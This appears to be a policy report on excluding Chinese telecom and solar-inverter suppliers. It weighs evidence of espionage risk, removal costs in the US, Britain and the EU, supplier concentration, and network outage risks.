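Journalists have reported several cases of alleged misuse. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found "backdoors" in Huawei equipment in Italy years earlier. Vodafone said the supposed backdoor was Telnet, a common diagnostic tool, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access. Huawei described the problems as technical mistakes and said it had corrected them. This case is weak evidence of spying, because a forgotten diagnostic tool and a deliberate backdoor can look the same.

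In December 2021, Bloomberg reported a more serious allegation. Former officials said Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a Huawei software update at an Australian carrier in 2012. The code had reportedly sent data to China and then deleted itself. Huawei rejected the account. The report describes exactly the attack that governments fear, but outsiders cannot check whether it is accurate because neither government has published the technical evidence.

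### How hackers entered American phone companies

In late 2024, US officials disclosed that a hacking group called Salt Typhoon, which they link to the Chinese state, had broken into several American carriers, including AT&T and Verizon. The hackers stole customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

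The largest American carriers used almost no Huawei equipment. In August 2025, security agencies from the United States and 12 other countries reported that the hackers had succeeded by exploiting publicly known flaws, including some in products from the American companies Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The agencies had seen no use of previously unknown flaws. Cisco, which investigated some of the intrusions, said the hackers had mostly used stolen login details. In one case they used a flaw that Cisco had fixed in 2018.

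Removing Chinese equipment would not have stopped these intrusions. Installing updates, protecting administrators' passwords and keeping control systems off the public internet would have helped more. The case also suggests that China does not need Chinese equipment to spy on a foreign network.

pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026) goes further, arguing that once attackers are inside a solar plant or substation, the origin of its devices becomes "functionally irrelevant". It cites Volt Typhoon, another group linked to China. This argument overstates the point, because a supplier that provides updates and remote maintenance does not need to break in. Its activity may also look like routine support, whereas an operator has some chance of noticing an intruder.

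The benefit of removal therefore depends on a network's other defences. Removing a supplier helps less if the operator has left known flaws open for years, because attackers can easily use those instead. It matters more when everything else is secure, since a hostile supplier may then be one of the few ways in. This supports the NCSC's warning against rushing removal at the expense of general security.

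### Reports of hidden radios in solar inverters

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, and others, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Utilities normally use firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China. A hidden radio could bypass the firewall and let someone switch off the inverter or change its settings.

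Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who would not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. It also could not find out how many products the experts had examined. The US Energy Department said undocumented functions might not be malicious, but buyers needed to know about them. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the American computer security expert Schneier (2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" and wanted more details and credible named sources.

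In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration put a similar claim in writing. It advised officials to scan solar-powered roadside equipment for hidden radios, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). The advisory cited federal and state reports of undocumented radios in inverters and batteries. The advisory made the finding more credible, but a critic quoted in pv magazine complained that it still did not make clear which equipment was suspect.

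These accounts make it likely that some products contained undocumented radios, but they don't show who put them there or why. A manufacturer might, for example, use one circuit board in several models and leave an unused radio on it. To find out whether that happened, independent experts would need to know the models, examine the radios and see whether they had ever sent data or accepted commands. According to the German broadcaster DW, no one is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

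Governments have acted anyway. In December 2025 the EU named inverters a high-risk dependency, citing cybersecurity and reliance on a single supplier (PV Tech, *EU identifies solar inverters as 'high-risk' in new Security Doctrine*, 2025). When the FCC (2026) listed foreign-made inverters in July 2026, it quoted an official finding that weaknesses in connected inverters "could enable" foreign firms to turn them off or collect data. A month later President Trump banned imports of inverters, transformers and other power equipment that might endanger the grid (Norman, *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks*, 2026).

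### Acting before an attack

The lack of known sabotage does not prove that the equipment is safe, because a state that could switch off another country's power would probably save this ability for a war or serious crisis. Using it would expose the method and prompt the victim to remove the equipment.

There is some evidence that China prepares in this way. In 2024 American agencies reported that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, probably so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. The group had hidden its activity behind outdated routers, many made by the American companies Cisco and Netgear. The campaign suggests that Chinese hackers want this kind of access and can get it without a Chinese supplier.

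Experts told Reuters that an attacker who controlled 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. Christoph Podewils, who heads the European Solar Manufacturing Council, puts the figure at about 10 gigawatts. The council estimates that Chinese-made inverters serve more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity, so even by his figure an attacker would need to control at most about 5% of it. European manufacturers would gain from a ban on their Chinese competitors, so independent grid engineers should check both his estimate and the council's.

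But the same reasoning can justify excluding almost any supplier. Nearly every modern device connects to a network, most governments can put pressure on companies in their territory, and no inspection can prove that a supplier will never turn hostile. If a lack of evidence counts as a sign of careful concealment, a supplier has no way to clear itself. *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington made a version of this objection when it opposed "overstretching" national security. Although China has an obvious interest in making this objection, overly broad exclusions are a real danger.

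The American inverter rule shows how broadly the argument can be applied, since it covers a German company's German-made inverters as well as Huawei's. A later exemption sensibly narrows the harm considered by excluding inverters that cannot connect to the grid. It would also help to limit the source of the harm, for example by requiring evidence that a particular state can control the supplier and has prepared attacks on similar systems.

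Governments should also ask for stronger evidence when exclusion costs more. Levi, Paoli and colleagues estimate in *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity*, an International Energy Agency commentary, that buying inverters from companies outside the countries the EU considers high-risk adds just under 2% to the cost of a large European solar project. For small installations with hybrid inverters or microinverters, it adds about 20%. Governments may also need stronger evidence to remove equipment that already works than to accept a 2% higher cost for new equipment.

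### Alternatives to removal

Operators can reduce the risk from a distrusted supplier without removing all its equipment:

| Measure | Risk it reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Flaws in the versions that inspectors examine | Malicious code in a later update |
| Segmentation, which separates parts of a network | An intruder moving from one system to another | Misuse of data that passes through the equipment itself |
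| Limits on remote access | Shutdown or spying through the supplier's normal connection | Hidden radios and malicious updates |
| Cap on a supplier's share | The number of users who lose service at once | Any attack that needs only the permitted share |
| Removal | The supplier's access, and dependence on its support | Flaws in the replacement, stolen passwords and missed updates |

Testing takes a lot of work. Inspectors must first establish that the source code they read produces the software that operators actually run, which engineers call binary equivalence. By the end of 2019 HCSEC had confirmed this for only eight versions of Huawei's products. Britain's four mobile operators were also using five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, so the inspectors had to examine each one, and a large update could force them to start again.

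Segmentation seems to have worked reasonably well in Britain. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that most operators' networks limited attackers' ability to communicate with equipment not meant for public use. This made flaws in Huawei's products harder to exploit, and the same design would protect against flaws in any other supplier's.

Limits on remote access suit inverters because they can convert power without a permanent connection to their manufacturer. Lithuania has restricted Chinese suppliers' remote control of larger solar, wind and battery plants since 2025. An owner can keep the equipment and manage it through a local system, but someone still has to check updates before installing them. If the reports of hidden radios are correct, inspectors would also have to open a sample of the devices, because a radio connection could bypass the firewall.

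Caps work better for phone networks than for solar power. If each supplier is limited to 35% of a phone network's base stations and one supplier's stations fail, most of the network keeps running. Europe had 338 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2024. A 35% share of that is about 118 gigawatts, more than ten times the amount that Podewils says could cause major disruption, so a cap would have to be very low to protect the grid.

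The American Security Project, a Washington research organisation, proposes security requirements for all critical components, with compulsory software audits or independent certification, because insecure inverters can come from any country. These rules would address careless engineering and some of the weaknesses that Salt Typhoon used. They would protect less against a supplier whose government orders it to misuse an update, so that risk remains the best reason for removal.

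### Measuring the benefit

Successful sabotage is too rare for a count of attacks to show whether removal works. A better method would be to have the same inspectors examine the old equipment and its replacement, then compare how many serious flaws each contains and how easily an attacker could reach them. Governments could also hire testers to attack a network before and after removal, with some acting as a hostile supplier that has maintenance access.

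Researchers could also compare intrusions and outages in Sweden, which ordered Huawei out of 5G, and Germany, which lets operators keep Huawei's antennas. They would have to allow for other differences, since a government that is strict about suppliers may also be strict about passwords and updates.

Britain has collected part of this evidence. HCSEC's reports describe the flaws in Huawei's products in unusual detail, and Ofcom's unpublished reports to the minister track how much of the equipment operators have removed. Ofcom's figures can measure compliance with the order but not security, because a network with no Huawei equipment can still have unpatched routers. To estimate the security benefit, Britain would also need to inspect the replacement equipment from Ericsson and Nokia as thoroughly as HCSEC inspected Huawei's.

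## What does removal cost, how long does it take, and who pays?

Carriers in the US reimbursement programme expected to spend $4.98 billion on replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. By June 2026, almost four years after the FCC approved their applications, smaller carriers had finished fewer than half of their projects. The federal government is paying for most of this work, whereas British operators have to pay for their own removals. Estimates for the EU's CSA2 proposal range from about €10 billion to €368 billion, largely because they include different things.

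### How the American programme works

Congress created the rip and replace programme in the law that also established the Covered List. Carriers with no more than 10 million customers could apply, but only for equipment obtained by 30 June 2020. Those with two million customers or fewer are called "Priority 1" and are funded first when money is short. They include rural phone companies, a Texas school district, a university in Michigan and Gogo, which provides in-flight internet access.

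Applicants first had to estimate their costs, using either an FCC catalogue of typical prices or their own figures with evidence. They submit invoices for reimbursement as the work proceeds, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). FCC staff and the accounting firm Ernst & Young check each claim against the catalogue. They also consider whether carriers normally incur such a cost when they change equipment, what the alternatives would cost, and how the new equipment's capabilities compare with the old. The last check should stop a carrier from charging the government for a much better network.

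Carriers have one year from their first payment to remove, replace and dispose of the equipment. The FCC can extend this by up to six months at a time if the carrier shows that the delay is not its fault. After the deadline, a carrier has 120 days to file its remaining claims, and the FCC can extend this period once. Any money the carrier has not claimed by then goes back to the programme, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Clarifies Reimbursement Eligibility of Costs Incurred After Removal* (2026).

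Carriers report their progress every 90 days and their spending twice a year, and the FCC audits them and inspects their sites. A carrier that breaks the rules and fails to correct the problem must repay everything it received. The penalties made public have been much smaller. In May 2026 the FCC proposed fining Stealth Communications $14,000 for refusing to let inspectors into two premises. Utah Broadband agreed to pay $11,000 after admitting it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC says less than 0.1% of the programme's payments were improper, but this figure does not measure how much old equipment is missing.

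### Why the first $1.9 billion was not enough

The estimated cost of removal had risen from $1.8 billion to $5.6 billion by February 2022, according to Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022). The FCC later approved $4.98 billion, but Congress had appropriated only $1.9 billion, so the FCC offered each Priority 1 carrier 39.5% of its approved costs and turned down Level 3, a larger carrier, for lack of money.

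A carrier with 39.5% of the money it needs cannot replace only 39.5% of its network. It has to keep serving customers on the old equipment until the new network works, and if it orders a complete replacement, it risks having to pay the other 60% itself. Gogo cannot run its old and new networks at the same time, so it has to finish and test the whole replacement before switching over nationwide. Viaero Wireless, a rural carrier based in Colorado, told the FCC that it could not afford to finish with only 40% of the funding, according to PhoneArena's *Some U.S. telecom firms still have Huawei and ZTE gear*.

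In December 2024, Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC did so in March 2025 and raised the allocation of every Priority 1 carrier still in the programme to 100% of its approved costs. These carriers received their first payments from the new money on 8 May 2025, which gave them until 8 May 2026 to finish. Level 3 received what was left, about 30% of its approved costs, and has until May 2027.

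The table combines figures from the June 2026 report with those in the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025):

| | December 2025 report | June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Approved cost estimates | $4.98 billion | $4.98 billion |
| Claims approved so far | $1.34 billion | $1.49 billion |
| Claims as a share of approved costs | 27% | 30% |
| Priority 1 projects certified complete | 13 of 126 (10%) | 53 of 126 (42%) |

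By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved less in claims than Congress originally appropriated. The loan may still have been necessary, because carriers need to know they will have the money before they order equipment, and they submit many of their claims later. The FCC took about two weeks on average to review a claim in early 2026, so slow review does not explain the gap. The final cost is still unknown and could be lower than $4.98 billion.

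The 42% completion rate counts projects, not companies, and Viaero alone has 22 projects. A carrier can certify a project as complete only after it has disposed of the old network and finished the new one. Nemont, a telephone cooperative in Montana, had already removed all its Chinese equipment but still had to install and test the replacement. Carriers have therefore probably removed Huawei and ZTE equipment from more networks than the completion rate suggests.

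### Extensions and repayment of the loan

Once the money arrived, other causes of delay became more important. In the latest progress reports, about 35% of carriers had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% reported labour shortages, 15% bad weather and 11% problems with permits or site access. Some of the increase may occur only because carriers stop filing these reports when they finish, which leaves the more difficult projects in the data.

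The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) describes how a few missing parts can hold up a project. Advantage Cellular had removed all its old equipment but was waiting for three replacement items, which its supplier had delayed partly because of a memory chip shortage. Northern Michigan University needed steel for its last three towers. Viaero was competing with data centres for power equipment and with large carriers for qualified tower climbers. It promised to remove all its Huawei equipment by the end of 2026.

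The FCC granted 26 extensions in May and four more in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*. It granted another four on 3 September. By then most other Priority 1 carriers had a deadline of 8 November 2026, but the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks* (2026) gave one of the four, NfinityLink, until March 2027. NfinityLink had suffered a ransomware attack, and its new supplier needed up to a year to deliver core network equipment because of demand from data centres. The FCC's next report to Congress, due in mid-December, should show how many carriers met the November deadline.

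On 4 September the FCC (2026) announced that it had repaid the $3.08 billion loan early. The money came from a June auction of mobile spectrum licences that raised $3.57 billion. Congress had ordered the auction in the same law that authorised the loan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum*. The public still paid for the programme, because the government could have spent the auction money on something else.

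### What British operators expected to pay

Britain set no money aside to reimburse its operators. On 14 July 2020 the digital secretary told MPs that the restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion in total and delay 5G by two to three years. Up to £1 billion of this came from the earlier 35% cap. BT estimated its cost at £500 million over five years and said it could meet the stricter July rules within that sum. A few days earlier, Vodafone had told MPs that full removal would cost it a "low single-figure" number of billions. These are all forecasts made before the work began, and operators that wanted more time had a reason to stress the expense.

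The evidence on delay is also weak. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Ben Poskaitis, the founder of NetCov, blamed the Huawei replacement for London's poor 5G. The median download speed was about 115 megabits per second in London and 185 in Glasgow. But London also has dense buildings, crowded networks and difficult planning conditions for new masts. NetCov installs signal boosters in commercial buildings, so it benefits when people worry about bad reception. A better test would compare London sites that used Huawei with similar sites that never did, before and after the replacement.

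### The extra cost of early replacement

Network equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, so operators would have replaced much of it even without a removal order. The order's cost is the value of the useful life that operators lose by replacing equipment early.

Suppose a base station costs €100,000 and lasts ten years. If the government orders its removal after six years, the operator loses four years of use. The extra cost is 4/10 of €100,000, or €40,000:

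| Age at removal | Price of the replacement | Extra cost of early removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | €100,000 | €70,000 |
| 6 years | €100,000 | €40,000 |
| 10 years | €100,000 | €0 |

The operator pays €100,000 in every case, but in the last case it would have spent the money that year anyway. The calculation assumes the new base station costs the same and lasts as long as the old one. It leaves out interest, higher prices, rushed labour and the cost of running two networks during the replacement, so the extra cost would usually be somewhat higher.

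A later deadline therefore reduces the cost. Equipment that a British operator installed in 2019 will be about eight years old at the 2027 deadline, so on these assumptions removing it early costs a fifth of its price. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that supports the EU proposal, says in *European Commission's Proposal Wants to Secure Telecom and 17 Other Critical Industries* that operators that changed supplier when they upgraded to 5G had no extra cost or delay. This is plausible for operators that chose their own timing, but it is weak evidence about those that would have to remove fairly new 5G equipment within 36 months.

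### Competing estimates for the EU proposal

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the cost for mobile operators at €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years. *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026), by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade association, gives a much higher figure. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents Chinese companies in Europe, produced the highest estimate with the accounting firm KPMG, according to Gao's *EU Plan to Replace Chinese Technology May Cost USD433 Billion, Report Says* (2026).

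| Estimate by | Funded by | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The EU | Mobile operators over three years | €10.2–12.9 billion |
| GSMA Intelligence | Seven telecoms groups, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Vodafone | Mobile, fixed and transport networks | €30–40 billion |
| China Chamber of Commerce to the EU and KPMG | Presumably the chamber | 18 critical sectors over five years, including wider economic losses | €367.8 billion |

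The Commission and the operators disagree less than these totals suggest. Only €16–22 billion of GSMA Intelligence's total is for mobile networks, which the Commission also counted. Most of the rest is for fixed broadband and transport networks, which carry traffic between sites. The Commission gave no estimate for either, although its proposal covers both.

Each figure has weaknesses. GSMA Intelligence complains that the Commission did not use operators' data. The European Parliament's researchers also found gaps in the Commission's analysis, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*. GSMA Intelligence had operators' data, but only from the seven groups that paid for its study. These groups serve nearly half of the EU's mobile connections. The study published averages that outsiders cannot check.

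For the €40 billion figure, GSMA Intelligence assumed that all other operators would pay as much per connection as the seven surveyed groups. This figure is probably too high, because GSMA Intelligence's own database shows that 71% of the surveyed operators had launched a network with equipment from high-risk suppliers in the past ten years, compared with 51% of the others. For the €30 billion figure, it assumed no cost for operators with no record of such a launch. This figure may be too low, because that method may miss some of the equipment.

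GSMA Intelligence also counts the full cost of buying and installing new equipment, and its middle estimate is €35 billion. If the old equipment had on average 40% of its life left, the extra cost would be about €14 billion. The 40% is only an illustration, and a proper estimate would need the age of each operator's equipment. Operators would still have to find the whole €35 billion by the deadline, which is about a quarter of the €141 billion that European operators have spent since 2021. Science and Technology Daily takes the €141 billion figure from a study that the operators' association Connect Europe commissioned.

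The Chinese chamber's total is the least useful for judging the telecoms rules, because only €57.4 billion of it concerns telecoms. Reaching that total would also require broad replacement of Chinese technology in sectors where the EU has not yet decided which products are key assets. The total includes €146.2 billion of direct losses, which cover both new hardware and write-downs of old hardware. If the chamber counted new hardware at its full price, it counted part of the cost twice. In the six-year example above, that method would give a cost of €140,000 instead of €40,000.

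### Who should pay for equipment that was lawful when bought

Operators that followed the rules have a fair argument for public money. Some British operators bought Huawei equipment under government-directed inspection, and ministers at first let them keep it, subject to a cap. The whole country also benefits if removal prevents an attack. Small carriers may be unable to pay for removal, which leaves the equipment in place, as happened in many rural American networks until Congress provided the rest of the money.

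The argument against compensating operators is that they chose a cheaper supplier and knew about at least some of the risk. In its *Research Notes*, Strand Consult accuses European operators of knowingly upgrading to 5G with high-risk suppliers, despite the position that all EU governments had taken. It counts about 30 networks in which such suppliers provide 35% to 100% of the radio equipment. If governments repaid these operators in full, competitors that had paid more for trusted suppliers would be worse off for having heeded the warnings, and operators would have less reason to heed the next one.

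Official warnings about high-risk suppliers did not always ban their equipment. The EU's 5G toolbox was voluntary, and Germany's agreement with its operators let them keep Huawei's radio equipment. An operator that relied on such an agreement has a better claim to compensation than one that kept buying after its own government had announced a removal date.

A reasonable rule would be for governments to pay for the remaining useful life of the removed equipment, not for a whole new network, and only if the operator bought the equipment before a clear official cut-off. The American programme has such a cut-off, but the FCC's main criteria for claims do not include the age of the old equipment, so some carriers may receive a new network in place of one they would soon have replaced. Small operators may still need the full price in advance, which a government could provide partly as a loan. Large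 operators can more easily spread the cost over several years, so for them a longer deadline may be a good substitute for a subsidy. They would probably pass part of the cost on to customers through higher prices or slower upgrades. Some may also seek compensation in court, as TDC NET did in Denmark.

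## Does excluding suppliers leave too few?

Mobile operators that cannot buy from Huawei or ZTE mostly choose between Ericsson and Nokia, with Samsung a distant third. The world market for radio equipment was concentrated before governments banned Huawei, and the bans further reduced the choice in the countries that adopted them. This makes it more likely that a single fault will shut down a whole network or several networks at once. It may also raise prices, although the public evidence for that is weak.

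### Measuring concentration

Vendor concentration can differ between one operator, its country and the world. An operator that buys every base station from Ericsson depends on one supplier even if its competitors use others. If a country's three operators each split their orders between Ericsson and Nokia, each operator has two suppliers, but the whole country also has only two.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

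Suppose three suppliers have 40%, 35% and 25% of a country's market:

40² + 35² + 25² = 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450

If the government bans the supplier with 35% and the other two divide its sales in proportion to their size, they would hold about 61.5% and 38.5%. The index would rise to about 5,270. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. In this example, that number falls from 2.9 to 1.9. Huawei had 35% of British mobile access in July 2019, but the other two shares are invented.

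A ban does not always increase concentration. If an operator replaces an all-Huawei network with an all-Ericsson one, its concentration index stays at 10,000. Strand Consult's *Fact-Check* reports that Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom both depend 100% on high-risk suppliers in Greece and the Czech Republic. If the two companies chose different replacements, those countries could become less exposed to a fault at one supplier.

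### Who sells radio equipment

Pascal (2025), in *Market Landscape*, gives each supplier's share of radio access network revenue in 2024, as estimated by the research firm Omdia. The last row is calculated from those shares:

| Supplier | World | World excluding China |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 34.2% | 20.9% |
| Ericsson | 25.7% | 36.0% |
| Nokia | 17.6% | 24.7% |
| ZTE | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Samsung | 4.8% | 6.9% |
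| Others | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| HHI (approximate) | 2,300 | 2,400 |

The market has since become more concentrated. Dell'Oro, another research firm, reported that its concentration index reached a ten-year high in 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, the top five suppliers took 97% of worldwide revenue, IEEE ComSoc reported in November. Core networks are somewhat less concentrated, with the top five suppliers holding 86.1% of the market in 2025, according to Omdia's *Market Landscape* (2026).

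The worldwide index understates how concentrated the market is for many buyers, because hardly any operator can choose freely among all the suppliers. British operators are not allowed to install Huawei equipment in their 5G networks, while Huawei and ZTE supply most of the Chinese market. If every country outside China excluded those two companies and the other suppliers took over their sales in proportion to their existing shares, Ericsson would have about 47% of the market and Nokia 32%. The index would rise from about 2,400 to 3,360.

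For the EU, GSMA Intelligence estimates that excluding high-risk suppliers would raise the index from 2,901 to 4,816 in mobile equipment, from 1,947 to 3,043 in fixed networks and from 1,538 to 2,057 in transport networks. Some product types would have even fewer suppliers. Three high-risk suppliers hold 70% of the world market for the equipment that runs fibre broadband lines, and without them Nokia would probably be the only large supplier left.

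### Concentration before the bans

Supporters of exclusion reply that operators and manufacturers created this concentration. Strand Consult says the number of major radio suppliers fell from more than twenty to a handful over two decades, mainly because of what operators chose to buy. Mergers also played a part. According to SupplyChainBrain, Nokia spent almost $18 billion on its rival Alcatel-Lucent, while Huawei's share of the global mobile infrastructure market grew from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2018. PYMNTS's *The Huawei Question* put the combined share of Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson in European radio equipment at 90%, in an article that treated a wider Huawei ban as still to come.

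The reply is right about the world market. Even the rise in 2025 does not look like an effect of the bans, because Huawei gained share that year. Huawei overtook Nokia as the second-largest supplier outside China, according to Omdia's rankings in TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn*.

But earlier concentration is a poor defence of a ban, because removing one supplier out of three hurts buyers much more than removing one out of twenty. PYMNTS compares the possible result to a cartel in which Huawei agrees to stay out of some markets in return for having others to itself. Competition authorities would punish companies for such an agreement, yet governments could divide the world in much the same way through security rules.

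### Supplier choice in Britain

When Britain announced its Huawei ban in 2020, TechCentral's *Huawei ban spurs new competition for Ericsson, Nokia* (2020) described a rare opportunity for newcomers such as Altiostar and Qualcomm. BloombergQuint's *U.K. Phone Market Will Be Duopoly for Years After Huawei Ban* instead predicted years with only two major suppliers, and that forecast has been right so far.

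Vodafone originally planned to start replacing Huawei equipment with Samsung's at about 2,500 British sites. After merging with Three, it dropped Samsung and chose Ericsson for 10,000 sites and Nokia for 7,000, according to TelecomTV's *Samsung squeezed out of VodafoneThree’s £2bn UK network refresh*. Virgin Media O2 made Ericsson its main radio supplier and gave Nokia a smaller role (Converge Digest's *Ericsson and Nokia expand roles in Virgin Media O2’s UK 5G RAN*). BT had picked the same two companies in 2020. All three British mobile networks therefore rely on what TelecomTV calls a "de facto Ericsson/Nokia duopoly".

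The ban is only part of the explanation, since VodafoneThree could legally have kept Samsung. Strand Consult cites the decision as evidence that operators care more about technology and commercial terms than about the number of suppliers. That seems fair, but it also means a government cannot count on operators to preserve a third supplier for the country's benefit.

National shares can also hide local dependence on one supplier. Ericsson alone will supply VodafoneThree's radio equipment in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff, Belfast and several other cities, so Nokia's 7,000 sites elsewhere would not help a customer in London if Ericsson's radios failed. Ericsson is also building VodafoneThree's new core network, designed for 28.6 million customers, according to Shabeer (2026) in *Ericsson vs Nokia vs Huawei vs Samsung vs ZTE*. Nokia will maintain the old Three core for some years, which delays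 full dependence on Ericsson.

### Have prices risen?

The mobile industry has predicted large price increases since before most of the bans. In 2019 its trade association, the GSMA, estimated that excluding Huawei and ZTE would add €55 billion to the cost of European 5G. It attributed half of the increase to weaker competition between suppliers (The Express Tribune's *Europe's 5G to cost $62b more if Chinese vendors banned*).

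GSMA Intelligence estimated in 2026 that the EU proposal would raise prices by 24% for mobile equipment, 19% for fixed and 10% for transport. It adapted a method that competition authorities use to screen mergers. A supplier that raises its price loses some customers to rivals. If it merges with one of those rivals, it keeps part of that business, so it has more reason to raise prices. The effect grows with the share of customers who would switch between the two companies and with the profit on each sale. GSMA Intelligence applied this reasoning to a ban and assumed that the remaining suppliers would divide the excluded companies' sales in proportion to their current shares. If the largest remaining supplier took all those sales, the estimated increase for mobile equipment would be 43%.

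Operators would pay an extra €8.5 billion on nearly €42 billion of planned equipment purchases between 2027 and 2030, according to the central estimates. This excludes the cost of removing existing equipment.

The method leaves out much of what might hold prices down, such as Samsung expanding in Europe or a new company entering the market. GSMA Intelligence describes it as a screening tool that does not predict prices and is not suitable on its own for judging mergers between mobile operators. Strand Consult finds it inconsistent that the GSMA favours consolidation among its own members but objects to it among their suppliers.

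Experience so far gives little support for a 24% increase. Strand Consult claims that replacing Huawei need not cost more, citing operators in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Belgium and quoting the chief executive of one of them, Proximus. It also argues that suppliers set prices in a world market where Europe accounts for only about 12% of demand. But these operators negotiated while Huawei was still selling to many of their neighbours, so their experience may not show what would happen if the whole EU excluded it. An executive also has little reason to admit making an expensive choice.

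Long-term price trends don't settle the question either. The average price of a large base station fell by 5% to 10% a year for twenty years, according to a Dell'Oro analyst quoted in *Nokia, CommScope, Cisco, others raise equipment prices*, even as suppliers merged or left the business. Better technology could explain the fall, and Huawei was competing hard for much of that time. Ericsson is now raising prices on new tenders, but TeckNexus' *The Hidden Cost of AI* attributes this to AI companies' demand for components, which would have made equipment more expensive even without bans.

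A proper test would compare what operators paid for similar equipment in countries with and without a ban, before and after it took effect. Outsiders cannot do this because, as Pascal notes, prices are highly confidential and specific to each project. Prices probably rise where only two companies bid, but nobody has shown by how much.

### How a second supplier changes the risk

Concentration also affects how networks fail. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance in any year of a fault that stops all its equipment in a network. The chance of a total outage is then 2% with one supplier, but 0.04% (2% × 2%) with two that fail independently and carry half the traffic each.

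However, the chance that at least one of the two suppliers fails is higher, at 3.96%. The average loss of traffic stays at 2%. With one supplier, it is 2% × 100% of traffic. With two, it is 3.92% × 50% for years when only one fails, plus 0.04% × 100% for years when both do. A second supplier therefore replaces rare total outages with more frequent partial ones.

Now suppose that one of the two suppliers is distrusted, and that there is a further 1% chance each year that its government orders it to disrupt the network:

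| Suppliers | Total outage | Any outage | Average traffic lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two trusted | 0.04% | 3.96% | 2% |
| One trusted, one distrusted that can disrupt only its own half | 0.06% | 4.92% | 2.49% |
| One trusted, one distrusted that can disrupt the whole network | 1.04% | 4.92% | 2.98% |

If another trusted supplier can take over the distrusted supplier's half, removal is better in every column. The choice is harder if a ban leaves only one supplier, because average losses fall from 2.49% to 2% but the chance of a total outage rises from 0.06% to 2%.

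The right choice in that case depends on how much worse a total outage is than the loss of half the network. If it is exactly twice as bad, any risk of sabotage makes removal the better choice. But a total outage could be much more than twice as bad, because with half the network still running, people can often borrow a phone that works and emergency services may be able to manage. If it is four times as bad, keeping the distrusted supplier does less harm than removing it if the yearly chance of sabotage is below about 3.8%.

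This changes if the distrusted supplier can disrupt the whole network, for example by running the core. In that case, keeping it raises even the chance of a total outage once the risk of sabotage exceeds about 2% a year. The calculation fits Britain's original policy of January 2020, which kept Huawei out of the core and capped its share of the masts.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of sabotage. A hostile government would probably also wait for a war or crisis, so one act of sabotage could do more harm than several accidents.

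The assumption that suppliers fail independently is also optimistic, because they follow the same technical standards and may use the same chips or open-source software. If a quarter of each supplier's 2% risk came from a shared cause that stopped both at once, the chance of a total outage with two trusted suppliers would be about 0.52%, 13 times the figure in the table.

### The O2 and CrowdStrike outages

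On 6 December 2018, about 32 million customers of O2 and smaller brands using its network in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day. Ericsson software in O2's core network had stopped working because a digital certificate in it had expired. SoftBank, a Japanese operator, had an outage of more than four hours the same day. It later said Ericsson had told it of simultaneous failures at operators in 11 countries.

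The outage shows why it matters where in the network a second supplier's equipment is used. Radios from another manufacturer could not have kept O2's customers online, because their data had to pass through the same core. Spare machines also do not help much if they run the same software and contain a certificate with the same expiry date. Britain's other mobile networks continued to work, so the country had only a partial outage even though O2's customers lost all their mobile data.

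The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 spread much further. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed computers running Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks also lost the use of computer systems.

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows, so a national market share would have given little warning of the damage. CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that other people depend on. Each had chosen the product separately and had no reason to consider how many others used it. China largely escaped because few organisations used CrowdStrike, though organisations there were still exposed to faults in whatever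 they used instead.

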